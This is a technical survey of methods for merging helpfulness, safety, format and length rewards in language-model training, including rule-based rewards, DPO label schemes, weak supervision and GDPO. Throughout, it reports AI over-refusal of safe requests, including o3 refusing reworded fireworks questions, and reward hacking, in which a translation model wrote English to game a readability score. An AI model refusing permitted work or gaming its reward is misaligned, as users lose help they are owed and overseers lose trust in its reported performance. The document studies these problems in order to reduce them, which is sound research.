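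Applying the same F1 formula to the last two columns gives 81.7 for the helpful-only model, 97.6 for human data and 97.7 for rule-based rewards. The two kinds of safety training therefore perform about equally well overall on these public prompts. The rule-based model gave unsafe responses to 4.0% of the WildChat prompts, compared with 0.2% for the human-data model, but it wrongly refused fewer safe requests. F1 weights the two errors equally, so a developer who worries more about unsafe answers could reasonably prefer the human data.

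The case for rule-based rewards is stronger when human labels are scarce. Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 responses and trained a medium-sized model with about 0.5% of the large model's compute. On their internal tests, 94.9% of its responses were not unsafe, but it answered only 71.5% of safe requests. For a model of the same size trained with rule-based rewards, the figures were 94.5% and 93.7%, respectively. Mu and colleagues call this a rough comparison because different people labeled the two datasets.

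Safety training had little effect on general ability. The large model trained with rule-based rewards scored 74.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 75.9% for the helpful-only model. Their scores were within a point of each other on three other benchmarks.

### What the ablations add

Mu and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time, using medium-sized models and automatic evaluation. (Their appendix prints the headings for unsafe responses and over-refusals the wrong way round for these rows; the table follows their text.)

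| Variant | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | Hard refusals in ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 84.9 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Human safety data | 99.3 | 75.3 | 93.8 |
| Human safety data plus rules | 96.2 | 91.7 | 83.5 |
| Rule-based rewards | 94.5 | 93.7 | 76.7 |
| No reward model on safety prompts | 94.1 | 91.3 | 74.4 |
| No synthetic fine-tuning examples | 95.8 | 88.8 | 61.7 |
| Hand-set weights from −1 to 1 | 96.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
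| Hand-set weights from −10 to 10 | 98.6 | 87.7 | 67.5 |

Rules can correct an over-cautious reward model. When they were added to the reward model trained on human safety data, the share of safe requests answered rose 16 points and safety fell three points. Mu and colleagues report a similar correction of about 10 points for a reward model trained on outdated safety data.

Dropping the reward model on safety prompts slightly increased over-refusal and hardly changed safety. None of the three measures covers the quality of a helpful answer, so these results don't show that the reward model is unnecessary.

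The two sets of hand-set weights had F1 scores of 93.1 and 92.9, close to the fitted weights' 94.1, and each score has a standard error of almost a point. This agrees with Dawes's finding about simple weights, but only on the two main measures. The model trained with the smaller hand-set weights almost never refused in the ideal style, probably because those weights rewarded an ideal refusal only two thirds of a point more than an acceptable one, which was too little to outweigh the reward model's scores. Multiplying the weights by ten fixed most of this, but the model then refused more safe requests.

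The grader's size mainly affected over-refusal. The smallest grader judged 43.8% of propositions correctly on average, and the largest 93.6%. With the smallest grader, the total reward misranked 33% of comparisons on requests that should be answered but 5% on requests that called for a hard refusal, so it mostly encouraged refusing. Larger graders reduced over-refusal while safety stayed about the same. The style of hard refusals got worse with mid-sized graders and recovered with the largest.

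The balance between helpfulness and safety depends on the mix of prompts as well as the fitted weights. With the reward formula unchanged, raising the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to compliance prompts made the policy safer but more likely to over-refuse. Soft refusals were poor in style at first, when there were about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as compliance prompts. Making the numbers roughly equal improved the style without harming the other safety measures.

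### Limits and later work

The automatic evaluation uses the same grader as the training reward, although it gives the policy different prompts and leaves out the fitted weights. If the policy learned to exploit one of the grader's mistakes, the evaluation could miss it. It is some reassurance that Llama Guard 2, an outside classifier, ranked the models in the same order as the grader. It rated 98.8% of the human-data model's WildChat responses safe, 95.2% of the rule-based model's and 85.7% of the helpful-only model's. The human evaluation didn't depend on the grader, but the evaluators worked on the project.

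The method also depends on correctly labeling the type of response each prompt calls for, since a mislabeled prompt gets the wrong rules. Automatic labels matched human ones for 85% of prompts labeled for compliance, 90% for hard refusal and 96% for soft refusal. Mu and colleagues expect rules to be difficult to write for tasks like judging an essay. They suggest combining rules for simple requirements, such as avoiding slang, with a reward model for coherence. The results are also limited to 2024 models, which did not reason at length before answering.

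OpenAI reports using rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, though the first version of GPT-4 used simpler rule-based classifiers. It has also released the 518 labeled responses and the code for fitting the weights. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced OpenAI's next method, which teaches its reasoning models the text of the safety rules so that they can reason about the rules before answering.

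For GPT-5, OpenAI moved away from sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a technical question about igniting fireworks. The earlier model o3 answered in full when the wording was neutral but refused when it sounded slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. The newer reward is based on the content of the response and multiplies its helpfulness score by its safety score.

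Other researchers have kept the rules but usually don't fit the weights. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), which adopts the style of OpenAI's rewards, sets the points by hand. A safe response earns 1.5 points on a harmful prompt. On a sensitive prompt, a safe response earns 0.5 and complying earns another 1.0. Pretending to have looked up a safety rule sets the whole reward to zero. *SAVeR²* (2026) adds up four safety components and compares several sets of weights by training with each.

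Outside safety, Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer, and label each one's importance. This extends written criteria to questions that no general rules cover, but the weights again come from a model's labels. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* cites OpenAI's 21 safety rules and selects the relevant ones for each pair of responses. It then uses the scores on those rules to label the better response and trains a reward model on these labels, restoring the intermediate step that Mu and colleagues had removed.

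## Merging several scores into one preference label

A developer can also combine the scores before training starts and store only the result. The result may be a label for which of two responses is better, or a decision to keep one response as a demonstration for the policy to imitate. The judges and classifiers therefore run only once, over a fixed dataset.

The usual way to train on labeled pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). In the tilted policy $\pi^*$, a response's reward equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus an offset that depends only on the prompt. The offset cancels between two responses to the same prompt, so DPO puts the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a reward model's scores:

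$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

A reward model's ranking works for choosing preference pairs, because a pair only has to show that one response is better than the other. A demonstration has to be good in itself, and a fixed cutoff on the reward model's score is a poor way to select one because the zero point can change with every prompt. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) applies both a minimum score and a minimum lead to pairs. On most prompts, the best response must score above 6 out of 10 for helpfulness and lead the worst by at least 2 points. On safety prompts, a different judge scores safety out of 5, and the best response must score above 3 and lead by at least 1 point.

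### Choosing the winner

The simplest rule is to average the ratings. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), a large preference dataset, GPT-4 rated responses from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) uses the mean of the four as each response's score. A response with 1 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else therefore scores 4.0 and ranks above one with 3 for truthfulness and 4 for everything else, which scores 3.75.

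A safety-first rule avoids this trade. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) label the more helpful response as preferred if both are safe, and otherwise the more harmless one. In the cleaning-products example, with a threshold of 0.5 on the probability of "safe", this ranks the careful answer first, then the vague answer, the refusal and the harmful answer. The rule needs no penalty floor or exponent because it never puts helpfulness and safety on one scale. But a response just above the threshold beats one just below it, no matter how much more helpful the second is.

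SafeDPO applies a similar rule to existing helpfulness labels. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) explain in *Suan* that SafeDPO swaps the labels if only the less preferred response is safe and discards the pair if both are unsafe. It also requires a larger margin between the responses when only one is safe. *BSO* (2026) calls this requirement a heuristic because it does not follow from the original objective.

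These rules can still make a curt refusal the preferred response. To prevent this, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) ranks the safe candidates by a joint score for helpfulness and safety and picks the preferred response from them. It also favors responses that the model would plausibly write. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares human-written refusals with refusals its own model generated under a system prompt, and adopts the model's.

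With many safety rules, a developer can average only those that matter for a given pair. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* chooses a set $S$ of five rules from a pool of 100 to maximize

$$\sum_{i\in S}\Big(\big|\psi_i(x,y_1)-\psi_i(x,y_2)\big|+\gamma\,\mathrm{sim}(x,u_i)\Big)$$

where $\psi_i$ is a response's rating on rule $u_i$ and the second term favors rules related to the prompt. A small model learns to predict these five rules, so the judge doesn't have to rate every response on all 100. The response with the higher average on the five wins.

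A reward model trained on 1,000 such labels scored 95.1% on RewardBench's safety tasks, compared with 93.9% when the labels averaged all 100 rules and 93.3% with five random rules. The gain came from prompts that a model should refuse. On one group of 136 such prompts, accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 81.6% with all the rules. But on 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 95.6% with all the rules. Relabeling 5,000 of Anthropic's human-labeled pairs with this method had a similar effect. The overall score rose from 91.2% to 93.7%, but accuracy on the harmless prompts fell from 94.0% to 89.6%. These labels seem to push a reward model toward refusals.

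Choosing the rules with the largest gaps also has a weakness, because a noisy rule produces large gaps by chance. In the *ENCORE* experiments, rules with widely spread ratings were less accurate, and this method will tend to select them more often.

### Labels with a sign and a size

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, replace the plain label with a number. Their method, BFPO, starts with the more helpful response $y_h$ and the less helpful one $y_l$. With $s=1$ for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, the label is

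$$g=\tfrac{3}{2}\,s(y_h)-\tfrac{1}{2}\,s(y_l)-\alpha$$

The sign determines which response the policy should favor, and the size determines by how much. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives four possible labels.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.0 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1.0 |

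A negative label favors the less helpful response, so of two harmful answers BFPO prefers the less useful one. Training minimizes the squared difference between $g/\tau$ and the log-ratio difference in the DPO loss (without its $\beta$), where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that with $\alpha=0$ this is equivalent to reinforcement learning on a shifted product:

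$$\big(p_{\text{safe}}+E_s\big)\big(p_{\text{help}}+\tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the chance that people consider the response safe, $p_{\text{help}}$ is the chance that they find it more helpful than another response from the policy, and $E_s$ is the average safety of responses to that prompt.

The labels are not always consistent with each other. In the cleaning-products example, they place the careful answer 0.5 above the vague one and the vague one 1 above the harmful one. The careful answer should therefore be 1.5 above the harmful one, but that pair's label is 1. The least-squares fit across all six pairs gives rewards of 0.50 to the careful answer, 0.25 to the vague one, 0 to the refusal and −0.75 to the harmful one.

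Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs. The two baselines, DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), were trained to prefer the more helpful response in the first dataset and the safer one in the second. IPO uses a squared loss like BFPO's but gives every pair the same label.

| Method | Helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Harmless responses (%) |
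|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.7 | 39.7 |
| IPO | 13.2 | 89.8 |
| BFPO | 13.3 | 95.2 |
| BFPO with $\alpha=0$ | 12.8 | 92.9 |
| BFPO with $\alpha=0$ and unbalanced batches | 15.6 | 88.8 |

IPO has most of BFPO's advantage over DPO, so most of that advantage cannot come from BFPO's labels. BFPO was about as safe as IPO and somewhat more helpful when it was trained without the shift $\alpha$ or equal numbers of safety and helpfulness pairs in each batch.

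Liang and colleagues compared BFPO with safety-first labels on three base models, using one dataset with both kinds of annotation. GPT-4o rated the safety-first models higher on all three, by 0.4 to 0.7 points for harmlessness and 0.1 to 0.2 for helpfulness, although a reward model scored BFPO slightly higher for helpfulness. Safe RLHF, which keeps live reward and cost models, got higher harmlessness ratings than either. The comparison is weak evidence about the labels themselves, because both labeling rules were baselines for a different method and used different losses, but it suggests that BFPO's finer labels add little to the simple priority rule.

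The loss and the data can matter as much as the merging rule. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained several model families on safety pairs alone, DPO and SafeDPO made the models safe but prone to over-refusal, while IPO avoided over-refusal but improved safety only slightly. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on safety, with IPO far safer than DPO.

Constrained DPO relabels preference pairs to keep the policy's average harm within a limit. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, score each response with the Lagrangian reward $r-\lambda c$, where $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost from a separate model, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that cost. They draw a new label for each pair using the Bradley-Terry probability given by these scores, train with DPO, and measure the new policy's average cost. If it is above the limit, they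 raise $\lambda$ and repeat.

In the cleaning-products example, with the same costs as before, the careful answer beats the harmful one with probability $\sigma(0.8\lambda-1)$. This probability is 45% at $\lambda=1$ and 92% at $\lambda=4.25$, the value that earlier kept the expected cost at 0.15.

With a cost limit of zero, Liu and colleagues got an average reward of 4.26 and an average cost of −0.58 at $\lambda=0.4$. The cost of individual responses varied by far more than 0.58, so many must have exceeded the limit. Ordinary DPO had a higher reward, 6.16, but a cost of 12.45. A public Safe RLHF model had a cost of −11.64 and a reward of 0.39, though it started from a different model.

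### What a label leaves out and what it makes checkable

A plain preference label records which response won but not by how much. The reward model scores the careful answer 2 points above the vague one and 5 above the refusal, but the label treats both as simple wins. A lead of 0.05 that comes from an unstable rubric verdict also counts as a win, and DPO initially gives that pair as much weight as a clear one.

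The developer can discard pairs with small score gaps, as the LLM-jp-4 recipe does, or draw labels at random according to their probability, as constrained DPO does. The developer can also use the probability itself as a soft label. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists several ways to get a soft label, such as querying a judge repeatedly and averaging its choices, or applying the Bradley-Terry formula to a reward model's scores.

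A label also doesn't show which source decided it. If a classifier later turns out to be faulty, a developer who doesn't have the underlying scores can't tell which labels to redo. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) therefore store every step used to produce a label. A language model assigns each prompt a topic and five yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it asks for step-by-step instructions. It also assigns each response four yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it refuses. Eight written rules turn the topic and attributes into a verdict. From best to worst, the verdicts are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance.

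Anyone can recompute a label from these records and see which attribute produced it. The records revealed a flaw in an earlier version, which assigned the prompt's attributes separately for each response and gave the same prompt different attributes in 291 of 481 pairs. A traceable label can still be wrong if the model misjudges an attribute. Compared with six human raters, the model wrongly detected a request for step-by-step instructions in 43 of 182 prompts, an error that can make an unnecessary refusal count as justified.

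Lyu and Rahmani also tested how the labels affected a policy trained on them. They labeled 443 pairs twice, once with the rules and once by asking the same language model directly for a verdict. The two methods disagreed on 93 pairs. They trained Gemma 4 12B with DPO on each set, using five random seeds.

| Model | Refusals on 1,319 benign prompts (%) | Refusals on 655 toxic prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
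| Before training | 45.2 | 86.1 |
| Rule-based labels | 40.5 | 85.0 |
| Direct judge labels | 45.6 | 84.8 |

The rule-based labels reduced over-refusal by 5.1 points relative to the judge's labels (95% interval 4.7 to 5.5), with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. Since the pairs and the training method were the same, the labels caused the difference in over-refusal. However, the pairs came from a set selected using the rules, which may favor the rule-based labels, and the test counted refusals by matching text patterns without checking whether the answers were harmful.

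### Weighting votes by accuracy

When several sources try to measure the same thing, a label can come from a vote in which more accurate sources count for more. Suppose source $k$ picks the better response with probability $a_k$, and let $v_k$ be $+1$ if it votes for the first response and $-1$ if it votes for the second. If both responses are equally likely to be better beforehand and the sources err independently, Bayes' rule gives

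$$\log\frac{P(\text{first is better})}{P(\text{second is better})}=\sum_k v_k\log\frac{a_k}{1-a_k}$$

Accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 give weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. The two weaker sources add up to only 1.25, so they can never outvote the best one. They still affect how certain the label is:

| Sources that agree with the best one | Share of pairs | Chance that the label is right |
|---|---|---|
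| Both | 39% | 96.9% |
| Only the 0.7 source | 27% | 93.3% |
| Only the 0.6 source | 19% | 85.3% |
| Neither | 15% | 72.0% |

The weighted vote is right 90% of the time, the same as the best source alone, while a simple majority is right 83.4% of the time. Keeping only the pairs on which the 90%-accurate and 70%-accurate sources agree raises accuracy to 95.5% but discards about a third of the data.

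Weak supervision, a family of methods for labeling data with imperfect sources, estimates the accuracies without knowing the right answers. Let $m_{jk}$ be the rate at which sources $j$ and $k$ agree minus the rate at which they disagree. If errors are independent, $m_{jk}=(2a_j-1)(2a_k-1)$, so three sources are enough to solve for each accuracy:

$$2a_1-1=\sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}}$$

In the example, the first and second sources agree on 66% of pairs, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 54%. The values of $m$ are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, so the square root is 0.8 and $a_1$ is 0.9. Taking the positive root assumes the first source is better than chance.

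Shared errors can badly distort this calculation. Suppose the two weaker sources both favor long answers and therefore agree on 70% of pairs, with everything else unchanged. The estimates become 0.68 for the best source, 0.95 for the second and 0.72 for the third, so the second now outvotes the best one.

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) use Weaver, which applies weak supervision to 33 reward models and language-model judges, to pick a correct answer from 100 attempts by Llama 3.3 70B. Each source votes on whether a single response is correct, so Weaver estimates each source's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect responses. It first min-max scales each source's scores, turns them into yes-or-no votes with a threshold, and drops sources that nearly always vote the same way. It then finds the accuracies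 that best reproduce how often each pair of sources gives each combination of votes.

The method still needs some labels. Saad-Falcon and colleagues label about 1% of the questions, often only five to ten, to estimate how many responses are correct and to set the thresholds. Setting the thresholds this way instead of fixing them at 0.5 raised accuracy by about 8 points. In another test, dropping the near-constant sources raised accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%.

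Across four mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks, Weaver picked a correct answer for 87.7% of questions. Taking the most common answer scored 72.2%, and a plain average of ten leading reward models scored 69.1%. Weaver also used more sources than that average, so the gap between them overstates the value of its weights. With the same sources, Weaver beat plain averaging by 2.4 to 10.1 points. With plenty of labels, logistic regression did 2.9 to 6.4 points worse when the scores were turned into votes.

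Saad-Falcon and colleagues leave training a policy on Weaver's labels to future work. Their tasks also have a single right answer, which the method assumes. A safety classifier can be right to reject a helpful but dangerous response, yet weak supervision could treat its disagreement with the helpfulness judges as inaccuracy and reduce its weight. It is safer to hold separate votes among the safety classifiers and the helpfulness judges, and apply a priority rule to the two results.

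## Training experiments on normalizing each reward

When reinforcement learning uses several scores directly, the developer must choose whether to standardize them before or after adding them up. The usual GRPO setup adds them first. Several teams have trained models both ways, and standardizing each score first usually works better, but the advantage is less consistent in independent tests than in the best-known paper on the method.

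### What GRPO loses by standardizing a sum

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two responses and two rewards that can each be 0 or 1. Total rewards of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071 with the sample standard deviation, or −1 and +1 with the population formula. A response that beats the other on both rewards therefore gets the same update as one that beats it on only one.

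Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), comes from NVIDIA. It standardizes each reward within the group, adds the results using the stated weights, and rescales the sums over the whole batch:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,z_{k,i},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{A_i-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)+\varepsilon}$$

Here $z_{k,i}$ is the within-group z-score of response $i$ on reward $k$. A response that wins on both rewards gets 0.7071 from each, so its advantage before rescaling is 1.4142, twice the advantage for a single win. The batch step stops advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards, and some runs without it failed to converge. Standardizing within the group a second time would instead reduce 1.4142 to 0.7071.

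GDPO also handles conflicting rewards better than GRPO. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that negative covariance between rewards can push the standard deviation of their total toward zero, which magnifies noise. Suppose two responses score 0.90 and 0.10 on helpfulness but 0.10 and 0.91 on safety. The totals are 1.00 and 1.01, and GRPO scales the 0.01 difference up to a full-sized update. Under GDPO, the two standardized rewards cancel and the advantages are zero.

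GDPO is still a weighted sum within each group, so a high score on one reward can make up for a low score on another, and the amount needed changes from prompt to prompt. It can also produce ties of its own. If two equally weighted rewards score three responses (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the normalized rewards cancel and all three responses get an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues use this example but write that GDPO would give the responses non-zero advantages.

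### Tool calling, mathematics and code

The first experiment trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
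| GRPO on the sum | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

The 3-billion-parameter model reached 40.9% accuracy when trained with GDPO, compared with 39.2% with GRPO. Part of the gain may come from correcting a mismatch in scale, because the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward.

GRPO without the standard deviation distinguishes earning one reward from earning two, as GDPO does, but the model trained this way never learned the format. This is probably because, without that division, format differences produce advantages smaller than 1, while correctness differences can produce much larger ones. Dividing by the standard deviation gives format differences a full-sized update on prompts where all responses are equally correct.

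In the mathematics experiment, a response earned one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models and tested each on five benchmarks. GDPO produced fewer over-length responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equal in one. The largest gain in accuracy was on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, where the smallest model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. During that model's training, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

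In the code experiment, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to pass tests and keep its responses short. The model trained with GDPO passed more tests than the one trained with GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. When the researchers added a reward for code that runs without errors, the two models' pass rates were within a point of each other, but the GDPO model had fewer over-length responses and fewer bugs on every benchmark.

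### Why lower weights changed so little

In the mathematics runs, the length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward. Both methods reached almost the maximum length score within about 100 steps, and correctness fell at first. Liu and colleagues then tried to prioritize correctness by reducing the weight on the length reward for DeepSeek-R1-7B. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses that were too long by at most 1.3 points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

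GRPO's formula explains part of this. Suppose four responses to a hard problem are all wrong, and two are short. With a length weight of 1, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. With a weight of 0.25, they are 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. Either way, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, because the weight cancels when only one reward varies. The weight also cancels when all the responses are correct.

Under GDPO, the smaller weight reduces the advantages on such a prompt to a quarter (before the batch step). But no reward on the prompt favors longer responses, so many small updates can still teach the policy to be brief. A stated weight controls how the policy trades one reward against another, and has less effect when the policy can raise one without lowering the other.

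Giving the length reward only to responses with correct answers worked better. When every answer in a group was wrong, training then did not favor the shorter ones. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, in percent.

| Training | Accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1 | 0.2 |
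| GRPO, length rewarded if correct | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, length rewarded if correct | 57.7 | 12.3 |

Conditioning therefore helped about as much as changing the normalization, and only the two together raised accuracy above the original model's. Some of the 4.6-point gain under GDPO probably comes from longer reasoning, since the share of over-length responses also rose. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so 4.6 points is a little more than one problem, although each score averages 16 attempts per problem. Changing the length reward's weight also had a more predictable effect once that reward depended on correctness. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long responses.

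### Weights that change during training

Another option is to adjust the weights as the policy learns. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) bases each objective's weight on its gradient, which is the direction and size of the update that the objective would cause on its own. If $\nabla J_i$ is the gradient of objective $i$, its influence is

$$I_i=\lVert\nabla J_i\rVert^2+\Big\langle\nabla J_i,\;\sum_{k\neq i}\nabla J_k\Big\rangle$$

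The first term is large when the objective would still change the policy a lot. The second is positive when improving the objective also helps the others and negative when it hurts them. For example, gradients of (3, 0) and (−1, 2) give influences of 9 − 3 = 6 and 5 − 3 = 2, so the rule favors the first objective.

The rule treats a large gradient as a sign that the policy has not yet learned the objective well enough. That is reasonable for a neglected objective, but an easy one can also have a large gradient early in training. In a case like the length reward, the rule could therefore give even more weight to the reward that was already dominating.

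A fixed schedule avoids this but requires the developer to choose the order in advance. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* uses GDPO and gradually increases the weight on a reward based on a knowledge graph.

### The same idea in translation and image generation

Ichihara and colleagues had proposed nearly the same method in 2025. Their MO-GRPO standardizes each reward within the group and adds the results, without GDPO's batch step. They prove that in very large groups with $K$ uncorrelated rewards, each reward has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage. With two rewards, both correlations are 0.71, no matter how much the rewards' original spreads differ.

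Their translation experiments show what can happen when one reward dominates. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more, and the model trained with GRPO learned to raise it by writing in English instead of Japanese. One such output scored 0.99 for readability.

When the target language was Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini, the GRPO model's translations beat the original model's only 33.2% of the time, while the MO-GRPO model's beat them 71.7% of the time.

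Much of that difference disappeared when Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text that was not Chinese. GRPO's win rate rose to 71.5% and MO-GRPO's to 74.0%. In the Japanese task, they also standardized rewards with a fixed mean and standard deviation estimated beforehand. This worked almost as well as MO-GRPO, which suggests that a sensible scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. But the statistics differed between text domains, so fixed values can become unsuitable.

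An independent test on image generation found a smaller benefit. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combined PickScore, a reward model trained on human preferences between images, with a checklist of yes-or-no questions about whether the image matches the prompt. An image that is missing an object also fails every question about that object's color or position. Training the image generator FLUX.1-dev on PickScore alone lowered the checklist score by 1.1%, and training on the checklist alone lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training on both with GDPO raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%.

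This shows that the two rewards complement each other, but not that GDPO is needed to combine them. GDPO won only 51.3% of direct comparisons with a fixed weighted sum of the same two rewards. On another image generator, people preferred the combined model in 64.1% of 1,899 comparisons, but the weighted sum was not among the alternatives.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful independent comparison on language models in *GD2PO*, where they used GRPO and GDPO as baselines for their own method. They trained three models to call tools, first with rewards for correctness and length, then with a format reward added. The length reward favored longer reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

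| Model | Two rewards: GRPO | Two rewards: GDPO | Three rewards: GRPO | Three rewards: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.5 | 50.9 | 47.8 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.2 | 61.6 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 | 55.4 | 56.9 | 60.7 |

With two rewards, GDPO did worse on two of the three models, though the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. With three rewards, it did clearly better on two models and about the same on the other. This may be because nearly every model earned almost the full length reward, so normalization had little to balance until the format reward was added.

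Other teams have adopted separate normalization for rewards of different kinds. In *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), one reward measures whether an answer is correct and the other measures how many tokens the model generates at once. Standardizing them separately reduced the number of tied advantages and made training steadier. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) report in *BalCapRL* that separate normalization also improved on GRPO for image captions, which they scored for accuracy, coverage and fluency.

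### Rare failures and noisy verdicts

Dividing a reward by a small standard deviation can make a rare verdict dominate the update. Suppose eight of 16 responses to a prompt have correct answers, and one of those eight is the only response that fails a format check. The table gives the advantages, computed with equal weights and population standard deviations.

| Response | GRPO on the sum | GDPO before the batch step |
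|---|---|---|
| Correct, passes format | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Correct, fails format | −0.88 | −2.87 |
| Wrong, passes format | −0.88 | −0.74 |

GRPO discourages the two kinds of failure equally, as the equal weights imply. GDPO discourages the badly formatted correct answer almost four times as strongly as a wrong one. This may help explain why GDPO eliminated over-length responses so effectively once they had become rare. But if the format judgment is wrong, GDPO strongly discourages a good response.

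Adding more rewards also dilutes the most important one. With five uncorrelated rewards, the formula from MO-GRPO gives a correlation of only 0.45 between correctness and the advantage. *What Broke & Why* reports four attempts with GDPO variants, none of which beat a single reward gated on correctness. It attributes the result of the first attempt, which used five rewards, to separate normalization diluting the correctness signal. These attempts are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, partly because one of the four runs ended when it ran out of memory.

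*RAR2* (2026), from Tencent and several universities, deals with noisy verdicts by removing unreliable criteria from the reward. A rubric judge checks every response against every criterion five times. A useful criterion gives consistent verdicts on the same response but different verdicts on different responses. If $\phi$ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same response, the share of variation in the average of $K$ verdicts that reflects real differences between responses is

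$$\rho_K=\frac{K\phi}{1+(K-1)\phi}$$

With five verdicts, this share reaches one half when $\phi$ is 1/6. The method estimates the probability that the share is at least one half and drops the criterion for that prompt if the probability is too low. It keeps criteria when there is too little evidence to judge them. Developers can also protect criteria they consider essential, which matters for safety because a judge may be inconsistent about a serious but borderline risk.

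More than 40% of the criteria were unstable during training on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Across five test sets, dropping unreliable criteria raised the average score from 30.6% to 33.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 43.9% to 47.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The baseline also averaged repeated verdicts, so the gain came from selecting criteria and not just from asking the judge more often.

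A deterministic judge gave more consistent verdicts, but its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than that of a judge that reasoned at length.

### Rewards that still cancel

Normalizing each reward separately does not prevent opposing rewards from canceling. In the cleaning-products example, the harmful answer's 1.09 from the reward model and 0.45 from the rubric offset most of its −1.73 from the classifier, leaving only a small penalty.

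*GD2PO* filters out such responses. Its strict version ignores any response whose standardized rewards have different signs. A softer version measures how much of the signal survives the addition:

$$\frac{\left|\sum_k w_kA_k\right|}{\sum_k|w_kA_k|}$$

and drops responses below a threshold. It also reduces the update for prompts on which few responses remain. The strict version had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on all three models with two tool-calling rewards, and the softer one was best on all three with three rewards. The gains over GDPO ranged from about 0.5 to 3.4 points.

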